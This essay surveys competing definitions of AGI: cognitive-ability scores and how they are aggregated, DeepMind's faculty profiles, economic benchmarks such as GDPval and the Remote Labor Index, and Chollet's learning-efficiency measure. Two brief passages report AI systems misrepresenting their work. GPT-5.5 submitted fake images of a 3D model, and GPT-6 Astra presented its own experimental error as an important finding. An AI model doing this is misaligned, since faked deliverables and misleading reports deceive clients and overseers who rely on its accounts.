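GPT-5 scores zero for long-term memory storage, even though a chatbot can seem to have learned a whole codebase that a programmer pastes in. It can answer questions about the code because the code fits in its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. To rule this out, Hendrycks and colleagues require every test of memory storage to take place in a new session. The tester might tell the system a phone number or a limerick and ask for it again after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, or state a preference about punctuation and check a week later whether the system still follows it unprompted.

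They use the term "capability contortions" for cases in which a system uses a strength to make up for a serious weakness. One example is using a long context window, a form of working memory, in place of long-term storage. This takes a lot of computation and can overload the model's attention, and they expect it to fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated context. Another is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. They think this hides two weaknesses: the model cannot reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no store of its own experiences that it can update. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

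Relying on workarounds for memory may not be a fault, though. People keep diaries and look things up, and an employer rarely minds if a worker checks her notes for a client's preferences. Google DeepMind's Burnell and colleagues treat memory as the ability to keep track of information over time, by whatever means. They point out that "long-term memory" and "short-term memory" are mechanisms of the human brain that may not be relevant to AI. Their view is the better one for a definition based on what a system can do. Hendrycks and colleagues make a stronger argument when they say that the workarounds fail on long tasks, because testers can check this by setting such tasks.

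The disagreement matters more now than when GPT-5 came out. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) surveys software that organizes a model's past interactions and retrieves them when they are relevant. It finds that this software substantially improves retention, but that memory remains "largely external to the model". Hendrycks and colleagues ban external tools, such as internet search, from their memory tests, but do not make clear whether a system's own saved notes count as an external tool. A 2026 system that keeps such notes might earn most of the 10 points for storage if the whole system gets the credit, and none if only the model does.

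### Adding up the abilities

The sum of ten scores, each out of 10, equals their arithmetic mean expressed as a percentage. Strengths can therefore offset weaknesses, so a system that could not store any new long-term memories could still score 90%. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. A slight change in GPT-5's profile affects the two means very differently.

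| GPT-5's profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 57% | 0% |
| Memory storage raised from 0 to 1 point | 58% | 49% |
| Memory storage and retrieval averaged into one ability | 61% | 54% |

Neither mean summarizes the second row well. A system can earn 1 point for memory storage by recalling the gist of a short story two days later. That point barely changes the arithmetic mean, although it would be the first sign of an ability that GPT-5 lacked. It also raises the geometric mean from zero to almost half, even though the system would still fail nearly every other test of memory.

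The system in the third row is the same as in the first, and only the list of abilities differs. Hendrycks and colleagues follow CHC theory in separating the storage of memories from their retrieval, whereas Burnell and colleagues treat memory as a single faculty. Depending on which classification is used, the geometric mean is either zero or more than half. Multiplying the scores also treats a zero as the complete absence of an ability, when it may only mean that a system fell short of a threshold.

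As a compromise, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) averages the results from a family of means whose exponents range from −1 to 1. An exponent of 1 gives the arithmetic mean, 0 gives the geometric mean, and −1 gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. By this measure GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%.

| Model | Exponent 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | Average over the range |
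|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

The first figure for GPT-5 is 58% because Fourati used an earlier version of the scores. The middle figure, 16%, is an artefact of how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5's true geometric mean is zero, but Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number so that the calculation still works. That number is arbitrary, and making it a thousand times smaller would halve the 16%. The overall score is less sensitive to this choice, and GPT-5 would still get about 22% if the zero were kept.

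Fourati argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because it is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average of cognitive scores are on different scales, so there's no reason they should agree. The more persuasive argument is that abilities depend on one another. For example, someone who cannot retain anything new will struggle with a job that takes weeks, even if she is very good at algebra.

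Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept this. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, and they warn that a system that scored 90% but had no memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. The choice of mean doesn't affect which systems count as AGI, because the definition requires 100% and every mean in the family reaches 100% only when all ten abilities do. It does affect how close other systems appear to be, so a figure such as 57% is a poor guide to how much work remains. Anyone who set the bar at 90% would have to justify their choice of mean.

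### DeepMind's framework

The framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 has no total score. They drew on brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of thought as well as psychological tests, so their list does not depend on CHC theory. Eight of its ten faculties are basic:

- Perception: taking in and processing information from the senses
- Generation: producing text, speech, movements and computer actions
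- Attention: focusing on what matters
- Learning: acquiring knowledge and skills from experience or instruction
- Memory: storing information and retrieving it later
- Reasoning: drawing valid conclusions
- Metacognition: knowing about one's own thinking, and monitoring and controlling it
- Executive functions: planning, holding back impulses and switching flexibly between ideas

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite, because they require several basic faculties to work together. Burnell and colleagues hypothesize that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten faculties will fail at some real tasks that most people can do. They say that researchers still need to establish how each faculty relates to practical performance.

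Hendrycks and colleagues cover much of the same ground but weight it differently. Their score gives 2 points out of 100 to working out what other people believe and 10 to speed, and it has no separate test of metacognition. Burnell and colleagues do not count speed as a faculty, because a machine's speed depends partly on its hardware and network connection. They recommend measuring it alongside every faculty, since a system that takes six hours to book a flight is much less useful than one that takes a minute.

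Their protocol has three stages. First, evaluators test a system on a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, developers should not have access to them in advance, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Second, a large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. Third, evaluators work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty and plot the ten results as a profile, with the uncertainty in each.

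Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier proposals, including the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. The second stage provides these comparisons. Percentiles also avoid most of the problems with thresholds, since a small improvement in a system produces a small change in its percentile.

Profiles can still be misleading. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties as able to match at least half of the human sample. It would outperform half the sample on each faculty, but not necessarily the same half each time. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would score above the median on all ten. Human abilities do correlate, so the real proportion is higher, but it must be less than half unless the same people are in the top half on every faculty. A system could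 therefore fall below the median on one faculty and still have more balanced abilities than most people.

The three profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems, and DeepMind does not appear to have published a profile of a real one since. One obstacle is a shortage of good tests. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues launched a competition on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The prizes came to $200,000, and the results were due on 1 June. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, the entrant zxsimon reports winning a prize for a test of executive functions. New tests cannot produce a profile until both machines and a representative sample of people have taken them.

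DeepMind's next benchmark, a set of 544 prompts, has the narrower purpose of testing how reliable language models are (Kelly, 2026, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), the questions are simple and everyday, and the aim is to find out whether a model answers them correctly every time. Reliability matters to any cognitive profile because a person who can answer such a question today can nearly always answer it tomorrow. Burnell and colleagues had already warned that an AI system may give wildly different results when it repeats the same task.

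### Do human tests measure the same abilities in machines?

To test working memory for text, Hendrycks and colleagues give a list such as "Apple, 9, Truck, 3, Lamp, 6" and ask which number came after "Truck". A person who has heard the list has to remember it. A language model still has the list in its input and only needs to find the right place, so the test is too easy to reveal a weakness in the model's working memory. GPT-4 got full marks on it, the same as GPT-5, even though Hendrycks and colleagues blame GPT-4's "imprecise working memory" for its trouble with long documents. They note that GPT-5's improvement appears in its reading score instead.

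Other tests are unexpectedly hard for machines. Counting the r's in "raspberry" tests a very basic reading skill in people, but language models process text in chunks that are often several letters long, so they do not automatically have access to the spelling. GPT-4 scored zero for recognizing letters and words but got full marks for writing essays. This combination, which would be astonishing in a person, was mostly a consequence of how GPT-4 processes text.

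Hendrycks and colleagues reply that their definition consists of tasks, not particular datasets. They usually treat a good score on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient, and they want testers to use the best tests available at the time. This protects the definition from a bad test but leaves a lot to the tester's judgement, and they accept that different people may give the same system different AGI scores. Burnell and colleagues prefer several tasks in different formats for each faculty, so that a quirk in one task does not decide the result.

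The way evaluators mark answers can also distort a score. In *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Reddy (2025) gave questions based on CHC theory to GPT-5 and other models and concluded that the theory is fundamentally incompatible with them. The evidence is poor, because the paper reports the models' exact-match accuracy on knowledge questions as close to zero in one place and 100% in another. Still, one of its examples shows how strict marking can mislead. If the expected answer is "Paris", a model that replies in a complete sentence gets no credit. Evaluators can fix this by marking such answers sensibly, without giving up the theory.

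Training on test material is a more serious threat. If a model has seen the questions before, a high score may reflect memory rather than the ability being tested. Many of the datasets that Hendrycks and colleagues name are public, including those for arithmetic and algebra. They advise testers to rephrase questions or write similar ones, and keep two sets of Raven's matrices private. Rephrasing is a sensible precaution, since *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites several studies in which trivial changes, such as different names in an arithmetic problem, greatly altered models' results. Private tests are safer still, but outsiders have to trust whoever runs them, which is why Burnell and colleagues want independent audits.

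### Do models have the same structure of abilities?

If human abilities form a hierarchy because of something specific to human brains, a machine's abilities might be organized differently. To find out, researchers have applied factor analysis and similar methods to the benchmark scores of many models, treating each model like a person taking a set of tests.

Studies of AI models have found a general factor even stronger than the one found in people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. In people, the general factor, g, is usually estimated to account for 40–60%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and ten benchmarks, and attributes 75% of the variation to one factor. It interprets this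 partly as a defect of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

Kearns offers another explanation. Larger models tend to do better at everything, so a factor that appears to be general intelligence may largely reflect size. Similarly, a psychologist who tested children aged five to fifteen and ignored their ages would find a strong general factor that mostly reflected age, because the older children would do better on every test. When Kearns built a statistical model that accounts for size separately, the dominant factor disappeared. The abilities that remained were easier to interpret and predicted results on other benchmarks more accurately.

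A strong general factor is compatible with GPT-5's uneven profile, because models can rank in much the same order on most academic tests while sharing the same gaps. The benchmarks in these analyses test subjects such as mathematics, science and coding. None of the five in the smaller study tests whether a model remembers last week's conversation. Even if one did, models that all scored zero would show no variation, so factor analysis could not detect that they lacked an important ability.

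In people, scores on reasoning puzzles such as Raven's matrices strongly predict performance on other cognitive tests. Hendrycks and colleagues say this may not be true of AI, and they weight all ten abilities equally because they do not know which matter most. Their caution is reasonable, but it limits what can be inferred from a test score. Psychologists can draw broad conclusions from a short test because they know how its results relate to much else that people do. Without those correlations, CHC theory supplies a checklist of abilities worth testing, and a machine's high score on Raven's matrices is mainly evidence that it can solve similar puzzles. Evaluators would have to test separately whether it can also plan a budget or diagnose a fault.

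### Disputes over the theory itself

Psychologists also disagree about whether CHC theory describes human intelligence correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, but they refer readers to critics including John Wasserman, and Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom. In Scientific American, the cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan rejects the idea that a g factor explains why test scores correlate. He argues that intelligence tests capture the values and conditions of a particular culture. Many teenagers now pass calculus, which was out of reach for people a few hundred years ago, but this does not make them more intelligent than their ancestors, who learned to grow food instead.

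Lupyan's doubts about g do little to weaken the AGI score, which does not use g, but the cultural objection is stronger. The score includes calculus, American popular culture and the rules of written English, and a highly intelligent person from another century or country would lose points on all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral, and suggest that others adapt the tests. They could also reply that their standard is a well-educated adult, and that any education belongs to some time and place. That defence is fair, but it means the score measures how well a machine matches educated people in one society rather than intelligence in general.

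The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further and denies that general intelligence exists. She argues that different problems need different abilities, and that some abilities conflict. Young children learn quickly and flexibly because their minds are still changing, which also makes them poor at long-term planning. If such conflicts are unavoidable, no mind could be outstanding at everything on the list. But a machine may not face the same trade-offs as a child's brain, and it would not have to escape them completely to meet a definition based on the abilities of a capable adult. Gopnik's argument is a stronger objection to the single total, because two minds with opposite trade-offs could receive the same score while being good at different things.

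## Economic definitions: doing the work people are paid for

Hendrycks and colleagues gave their ten abilities equal weight because they did not know which mattered most. In economic definitions, an ability's importance depends on how much paid work requires it. A job requires some mixture of knowledge, memory, reasoning and tact, and an AI system that does the whole job well must have that mixture or an adequate substitute for it. The best-known economic definition is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

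### The charter, phrase by phrase

"Highly autonomous" excludes a tool that a worker has to steer, but OpenAI does not specify how much supervision is too much. People still regard a junior lawyer as doing the work when a partner reviews the drafts, so an AI whose drafts get the same review could reasonably count as autonomous.

OpenAI's definition refers to "systems" in the plural, so read literally, it does not require any single system to be general. One system could keep accounts, another write software and a third design bridges, and together they might outperform humans at most work. This would be MIRI's "Kludge AI" spread over several machines. OpenAI presumably meant something more unified, since otherwise the "general" in AGI would add nothing.

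"Outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans, so the charter's definition is hard to place among the levels of Morris and colleagues. It also ignores cost. A system that drafts better contracts than a solicitor outperforms her even if it costs ten times as much, but few clients would hire it at that price. Todd takes the definition to mean that you would prefer to hire an AI over a human for almost any job. That reading includes cost, because employers consider price, but "almost any" is a stricter standard than the charter's "most".

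"Most" is a stricter or looser requirement depending on what one counts. Suppose an economy consists of 1,000 hours of work a week, and an AI system outperforms people at only some kinds of work.

| Work | Kinds of task | Hours | Hourly pay | Total wages | AI outperforms people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and finance | 20 | 200 | $80 | $16,000 | Yes |
| Administration | 40 | 150 | $20 | $3,000 | Yes |
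| Teaching and counselling | 25 | 300 | $25 | $7,500 | No |
| Building and cleaning | 15 | 350 | $20 | $7,000 | No |

The system outperforms people at 60% of the kinds of task and at work that earns 57% of the wages, but at work that takes up only 35% of the hours. It is an AGI by the first two measures but not by the third. If physical work such as building and cleaning does not count, the system's share of the hours rises to 54%. The charter does not specify whether physical work counts or how to measure "most".

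Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, describe the "Economic Turing Test" of Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes the test if it does a job and the employer decides to hire it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann's threshold for "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI, is passing the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay.

The charter also doesn't specify a year. "Work" could mean what people were paid to do in 2018 or what they are paid to do when someone applies the definition. Over long periods, the two can differ greatly. Around 1800, most people in most countries worked on the land, and machines now do most of the ploughing, threshing and harvesting that they did by hand. Measured against the work of 1800, farm machinery comes close to meeting the charter's definition and falls short mainly because it isn't "highly autonomous".

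### Other economic tests

Nilsson's employment test, which is older than the charter, counts whole jobs. It is harder to pass than a test of separate tasks because a job includes working out what the client wants, noticing that a deadline has slipped and coping when a colleague is ill.

Suleyman replaced the list of jobs with a single goal of turning $100,000 into $1 million within months. An AI that did this by building a business would have to research a market, design a product, negotiate with suppliers and handle complaints, so this short test covers many skills. But a trading program with no other abilities might also pass by luck. Most people would fail, including many who are very good at their jobs. Opportunities to multiply money by ten also attract competitors, so a system that passed this year might fail next year even if its abilities hadn't changed.

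Surveys of AI researchers use two milestones that sound much stricter than the charter because they cover all work, not just "most" of it, and include cost. High-level machine intelligence arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when machines can do the same for every occupation.

The most detailed wording is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute runs a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, known as superforecasters. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

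- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the human labour.

This wording specifies most of what the charter leaves open. It names the reference group, sets numbers for "most", excludes physical work and limits the cost. It also uses the performance of professionals in 2025, so the standard does not rise as people get better at their jobs with the help of AI.

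### How far the wording moves the forecasts

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when the two survey milestones would arrive. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports that the researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but of full automation of labour only by 2116.

These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. The second milestone should come no later than the first, yet the forecasts put it 69 years later. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, suggest that full automation takes longer because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. But Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider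 feasibility, not adoption, for both milestones. More likely, respondents pictured different things for each question, and may have thought of a long list of exercises when they read "every task" and of surgeons, nannies and head teachers when they read "every occupation".

The wording of the question changed the forecasts more than new evidence did. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was released, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues also cite the forecasting website Metaculus, where the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They caution that Metaculus's criteria for AGI are easier to meet than many definitions.

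In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast AGI under the institute's own definition. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. People often quote these years without the condition. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance lowers these figures to 40% and 60%, so the overall forecast reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

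| Milestone | Work covered | Standard | Cost condition | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | 2047 (2023 survey) |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | 2116 (2023 survey) |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | 90% of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | At most five times the cost of human labour | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens by 2100 (2026 survey) |

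Wording can't explain every difference in the table. The institute's milestone looks easier to reach than high-level machine intelligence, since it excludes physical work and allows some failures and a high price. Its panel also answered three years later, after a great deal of progress, yet gave a slightly later date. The panel was a different group, which included economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists. It was also asked when most of the experts on it would agree that AGI existed, which could be well after AGI first existed. The gap between the two milestones in the 2023 survey is better evidence of the effect of wording, because the respondents came from the same population in the same year.

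### How evaluators measure paid work

Nobody has tested an AI system on a representative sample of the economy. The nearest attempt is GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI built from the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) explains that OpenAI chose 44 occupations in which people do much of their work digitally, and that experts wrote 30 tasks for each, or 1,320 in total. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a client from a spreadsheet of prices. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and say which they prefer, or call it a tie.

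In February 2026 the best system, GPT-5.2 Pro, won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%. The usual headline figure, 74%, combines wins and ties. Later models have probably done better, since Brand and Burnham already thought GDPval was closer to its ceiling than similar benchmarks.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think it is a mistake to choose tasks by their share of GDP, because many tasks are not worth the price of a leading model. Their benchmark covers only fields where they expect AI to matter most, such as chip design, law and cybersecurity. That is a sensible way to track progress at the frontier, but a benchmark that leaves out the work AI is unlikely to affect can't show whether AI meets the charter's standard of outperforming humans at most work.

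The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance work that clients have already paid for. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed on the platform Upwork, such as a 3D model and animations for a set of earbuds, or a new arrangement of "Singing in the Rain". On average, each project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost the client $600. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

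When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The record rose to about 4% early in 2026. In July, Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the latest round. American export controls interrupted the evaluation of Fable 5 after 218 projects. If it had failed all 22 remaining projects, its rate would still have been 14.6%.

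Part of this rise came from changes to the harness. Brand and Burnham report that the first round gave agents only an hour per project and few of the programs they needed. By July they had 24 hours, and a second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files, checking them against the brief and sending back anything unsatisfactory. Fable 5 also had a spending limit of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because it is more expensive for the same amount of text. The charter is about "systems", so it is fair to count these improvements, but they make it hard to tell how much the models themselves improved.

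Human evaluation is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried using AI judges instead. The judges ranked the models in roughly the right order but overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate by a factor of almost three. Checking such work takes many of the same skills as doing it. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and an evaluator could tell they were fake only by opening the model and inspecting its shape.

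Neither benchmark covers its whole subject. The Remote Labor Index consists mostly of multimedia projects, because evaluators must be able to judge the work by looking or listening. Its automation rate of 16% therefore does not mean that AI can do 16% of remote work, nor does a score of 74% on GDPval mean that it can do three-quarters of office jobs.

### Good work on tasks, few finished projects

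In February 2026 the top scores were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. This gap is weak evidence that AI can do tasks but not projects, because the two benchmarks have a similar format. Each gives the AI all the information it needs at the start and judges one finished piece of work against a professional's. The largest difference is that GDPval mostly requires text and Office files, while the Remote Labor Index requires video, audio and 3D models, which AI systems handle less well. Task length is a less convincing explanation for the gap. In programming, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, but 新智元 reports that this pattern broke down on the Remote Labor Index.

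Better evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tested models on its own employees' work. In February 2026, one of its researchers tried to automate his job, and the AI failed every task. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that benchmarks, including GDPval, are a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in October. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and Epoch marked the results by the standards it applies to its staff.

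The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected such work from an employee or sent it back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It reported these failures as an important finding about the models. This mistake made the experiment's conclusion worthless, even though most of the experiment may have been sound.

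Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with the two newest leading models and four others. None met the standard for an employee. The test was small and covered one unusual workplace, but the same models did well on the parts of the tasks and still failed the tasks as a whole, so a difference in subject matter can't explain the gap.

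Suppose a project has 20 steps, all of which must be right, and a system gets each step right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the system completes about 36% of projects (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it completes about 82%. A small improvement in reliability can therefore greatly increase the number of finished projects, and so can a second agent that catches mistakes.

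A researcher on the Remote Labor Index team describes the same problem in HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026). An AI can design an attractive window, but if the dimensions are wrong, no client will pay for it. She says agents complete parts of the work but are not reliable from beginning to end.

A job involves more than finishing projects. None of these benchmarks includes a client who changes her mind halfway through, and GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also leave out the company policies and half-remembered conversations that an employee has to take into account. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) uses a definition limited to intellectual tasks that people do with a computer, and concedes that this leaves out most jobs, where using a computer is one task among many. Brand and Burnham expect that even AI with perfect scores would change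 office jobs more than eliminate them, with people spending less time doing tasks and more time delegating them and checking the results.

### Is economic value a sign of intelligence?

Hendrycks and colleagues object that economic value is not a cognitive property. The iPhone earns billions of dollars, and nobody thinks this makes it intelligent. This is a good objection to any definition based on revenue, such as the $100 billion profit threshold that OpenAI reportedly agreed with Microsoft, and it also counts against Suleyman's test. It is much weaker against the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires systems to do people's work better than people do. An iPhone makes money for Apple without doing anyone's job, but a system that met the charter's definition would need some ability to do the work, whether or not that ability resembled a human one.

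Pay is still an odd way to decide which abilities matter. Comforting a friend, bringing up one's own children and working out a proof for pleasure all take intelligence and earn nothing. One could value unpaid childcare at what a nanny would charge, but friendship has no such price. Wages also depend on how many people can do a job and how rich their customers are. A translator may earn several times as much in Zurich as in Manila for the same work, so measuring work by wages could qualify a system as AGI in one country but not in another. A defender of the charter can reply that paid work is varied enough to serve as a sample of what intelligent beings do. This is plausible for paid work as a whole, but less so for the digital work that the benchmarks cover, which includes very little comforting or childcare.

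### Potential and actual substitution

A machine may be able to do a job long before anyone gives it the job. A country could require a human notary to witness every will, and parents might refuse to leave a baby with a machine, however competent. If AGI required machines to have replaced workers, a change in the law could determine whether AGI existed, even if the machines' abilities stayed the same. This is why Nilsson asked only for the potential to automate jobs, and why Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself. Todd makes a similar exception for some kinds of art.

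Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability exists, companies adopt it, and it affects society. The gaps between these stages can be long. Electrification took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, although ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

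Aguilera Briones concludes that economic definitions can't settle whether current systems qualify as AGI without evidence that AI is substituting for labour. This is true of definitions that require actual substitution, but if a definition requires only the potential for it, evaluators could test a system by having it do a job for several months under ordinary conditions. Such trials would be slow and expensive, but Mann's test is an example of what one might look like.

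Actual substitution has one advantage as evidence over a laboratory's demonstration of its own system, because employers lose money if they are wrong, while the laboratory has every reason to choose tasks that suit the system. But employers also replace people with things that do the job worse. Many companies have replaced receptionists with recorded menus, and callers would not say the menus do better. The charter's wording is about outperforming workers, and replacing them is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to meet it.

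### A standard that moves

When a machine takes over some work, the price of that work usually falls, which is a problem for any definition that measures current economic value. In the example economy, the AI outperforms people at work that earns $19,000 of the $33,500 in weekly wages. Suppose that it takes over all of this work and competition cuts the price to a tenth, while everything else stays the same. The automated work is now worth $1,900 and the rest is still worth $14,500. The system's share has fallen from 57% to 12%, so it no longer counts as an AGI under such a definition, even though its abilities have not changed.

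Something like this has already happened on a small scale at Epoch. Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task from their evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. The change makes sense for an organization that wants to know what its staff still have to do. But a score on the remaining tasks doesn't measure how much of the original job AI has taken over, and the score could stay low even as AI did more of that job.

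The obvious solution is to fix a year for both the work and its prices. A system would then not lose its status by succeeding, but the standard would become less relevant as the economy changes, as the example of farming shows. A definition based on the work of the 2020s would be useful for a decade or two, which may be long enough. The definition would at least have to name the year, which the charter does not do.

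### Why people still use economic definitions

The main argument for an economic definition is that it tracks the consequence most people care about. Someone choosing a career or planning a pension system needs to know whether machines will be able to do the work people now live on, much more than how well they score on a test of working memory. Todd argues that this is also the reason for setting the bar at the human level. An AI with narrower abilities than a person makes workers more productive, as earlier technologies did, but one that can do almost everything a person can is more like an addition to the labour force. It could lead to explosive economic growth or leave people with little power.

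Work is also difficult to fake. A client who wants a window that fits her wall will notice if it doesn't fit, and she does not care whether the designer has seen similar questions before. A finished job therefore has better construct validity than most tests, at least as a measure of the ability to do jobs.

But AI may have its largest consequences before it can do most jobs. Todd thinks that AI could automate AI research before it can do most other work, and that this might speed up progress enough to bring fully general AI soon afterwards. Sarma and colleagues add that systems could become dangerous in cybersecurity or biology without being general by any definition. A system that automated AI research but could not run a classroom or a building site might fall well short of the charter's "most" threshold, but it would matter more to the economy than many systems that came closer.

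## Learning definitions: how efficiently a system acquires new skills

Under economic definitions, a system gets full credit for doing a job regardless of how it acquired the ability. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that intelligence is the ability to learn efficiently and that skill is only its product. ARC Prize, the foundation he later started with Mike Knoop, defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

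### How developers buy skill

A person who plays chess well must have learned to, and Chollet thinks this is why people take good chess as a sign of intelligence. The inference fails for machines, because their developers can give them skill without much ability to learn.

A system can perform well on a task because its developers built in the knowledge it needs. If an engineer solves a question from an IQ test and writes her solution as a program, the program will get that question right, but the only intelligence involved was hers. Chollet compares such a program to the ink and paper of a written proof.

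Developers can also use enormous amounts of data. Chollet describes a program that stores situations from a video game with a good move for each, then looks up the closest match when it has to act. With enough stored situations, it could play almost any game superbly while remaining a lookup table. He saw a similar weakness in OpenAI Five, which beat top Dota 2 players after training on 45,000 years of play. Within days, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, while a strong human player can do well with an unfamiliar character on the first try.

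A high score on a familiar task is poor evidence of intelligence unless the measure accounts for what the system already knew and how much it practised.

### Separating the learner from the skill

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks require it to generalize. The scope matters because he regards all intelligence, including human intelligence, as specialized. He would measure machines on tasks that people can learn, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted a single scale for every possible agent.

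His model has three parts. A task presents situations and scores the responses. A skill program produces the responses. An intelligent system writes the skill program. In chess, a situation is a position on the board, the skill program might be a neural network that chooses moves, and the intelligent system is the algorithm that trains the network. During training, the intelligent system uses feedback from the task to write better skill programs. During evaluation, the final program has to handle new situations without further help.

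A skill program can perform a task well without being intelligent, because intelligence is a property of whatever produced the program. Deep Blue was a skill program for chess, and the intelligence behind it was that of the engineers at IBM.

### The formula

Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet puts numbers on this with Kolmogorov complexity, or shortest-program length in bits. Let S be the shortest program that does a task well enough in the evaluation, and let T be the shortest program that does as well as possible in training. K(S) is the complexity of S, and K(S | T) is how many further bits it takes to produce S for someone who already has T. The generalization difficulty of the task is

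GD = K(S | T) / K(S)

If T already works in the evaluation, GD is 0 and the task requires no generalization. If T is no help at all, GD is 1. (Chollet's wording describes GD as the share of S that T explains, but his formula gives the share that T leaves unexplained, which is also what his argument requires.)

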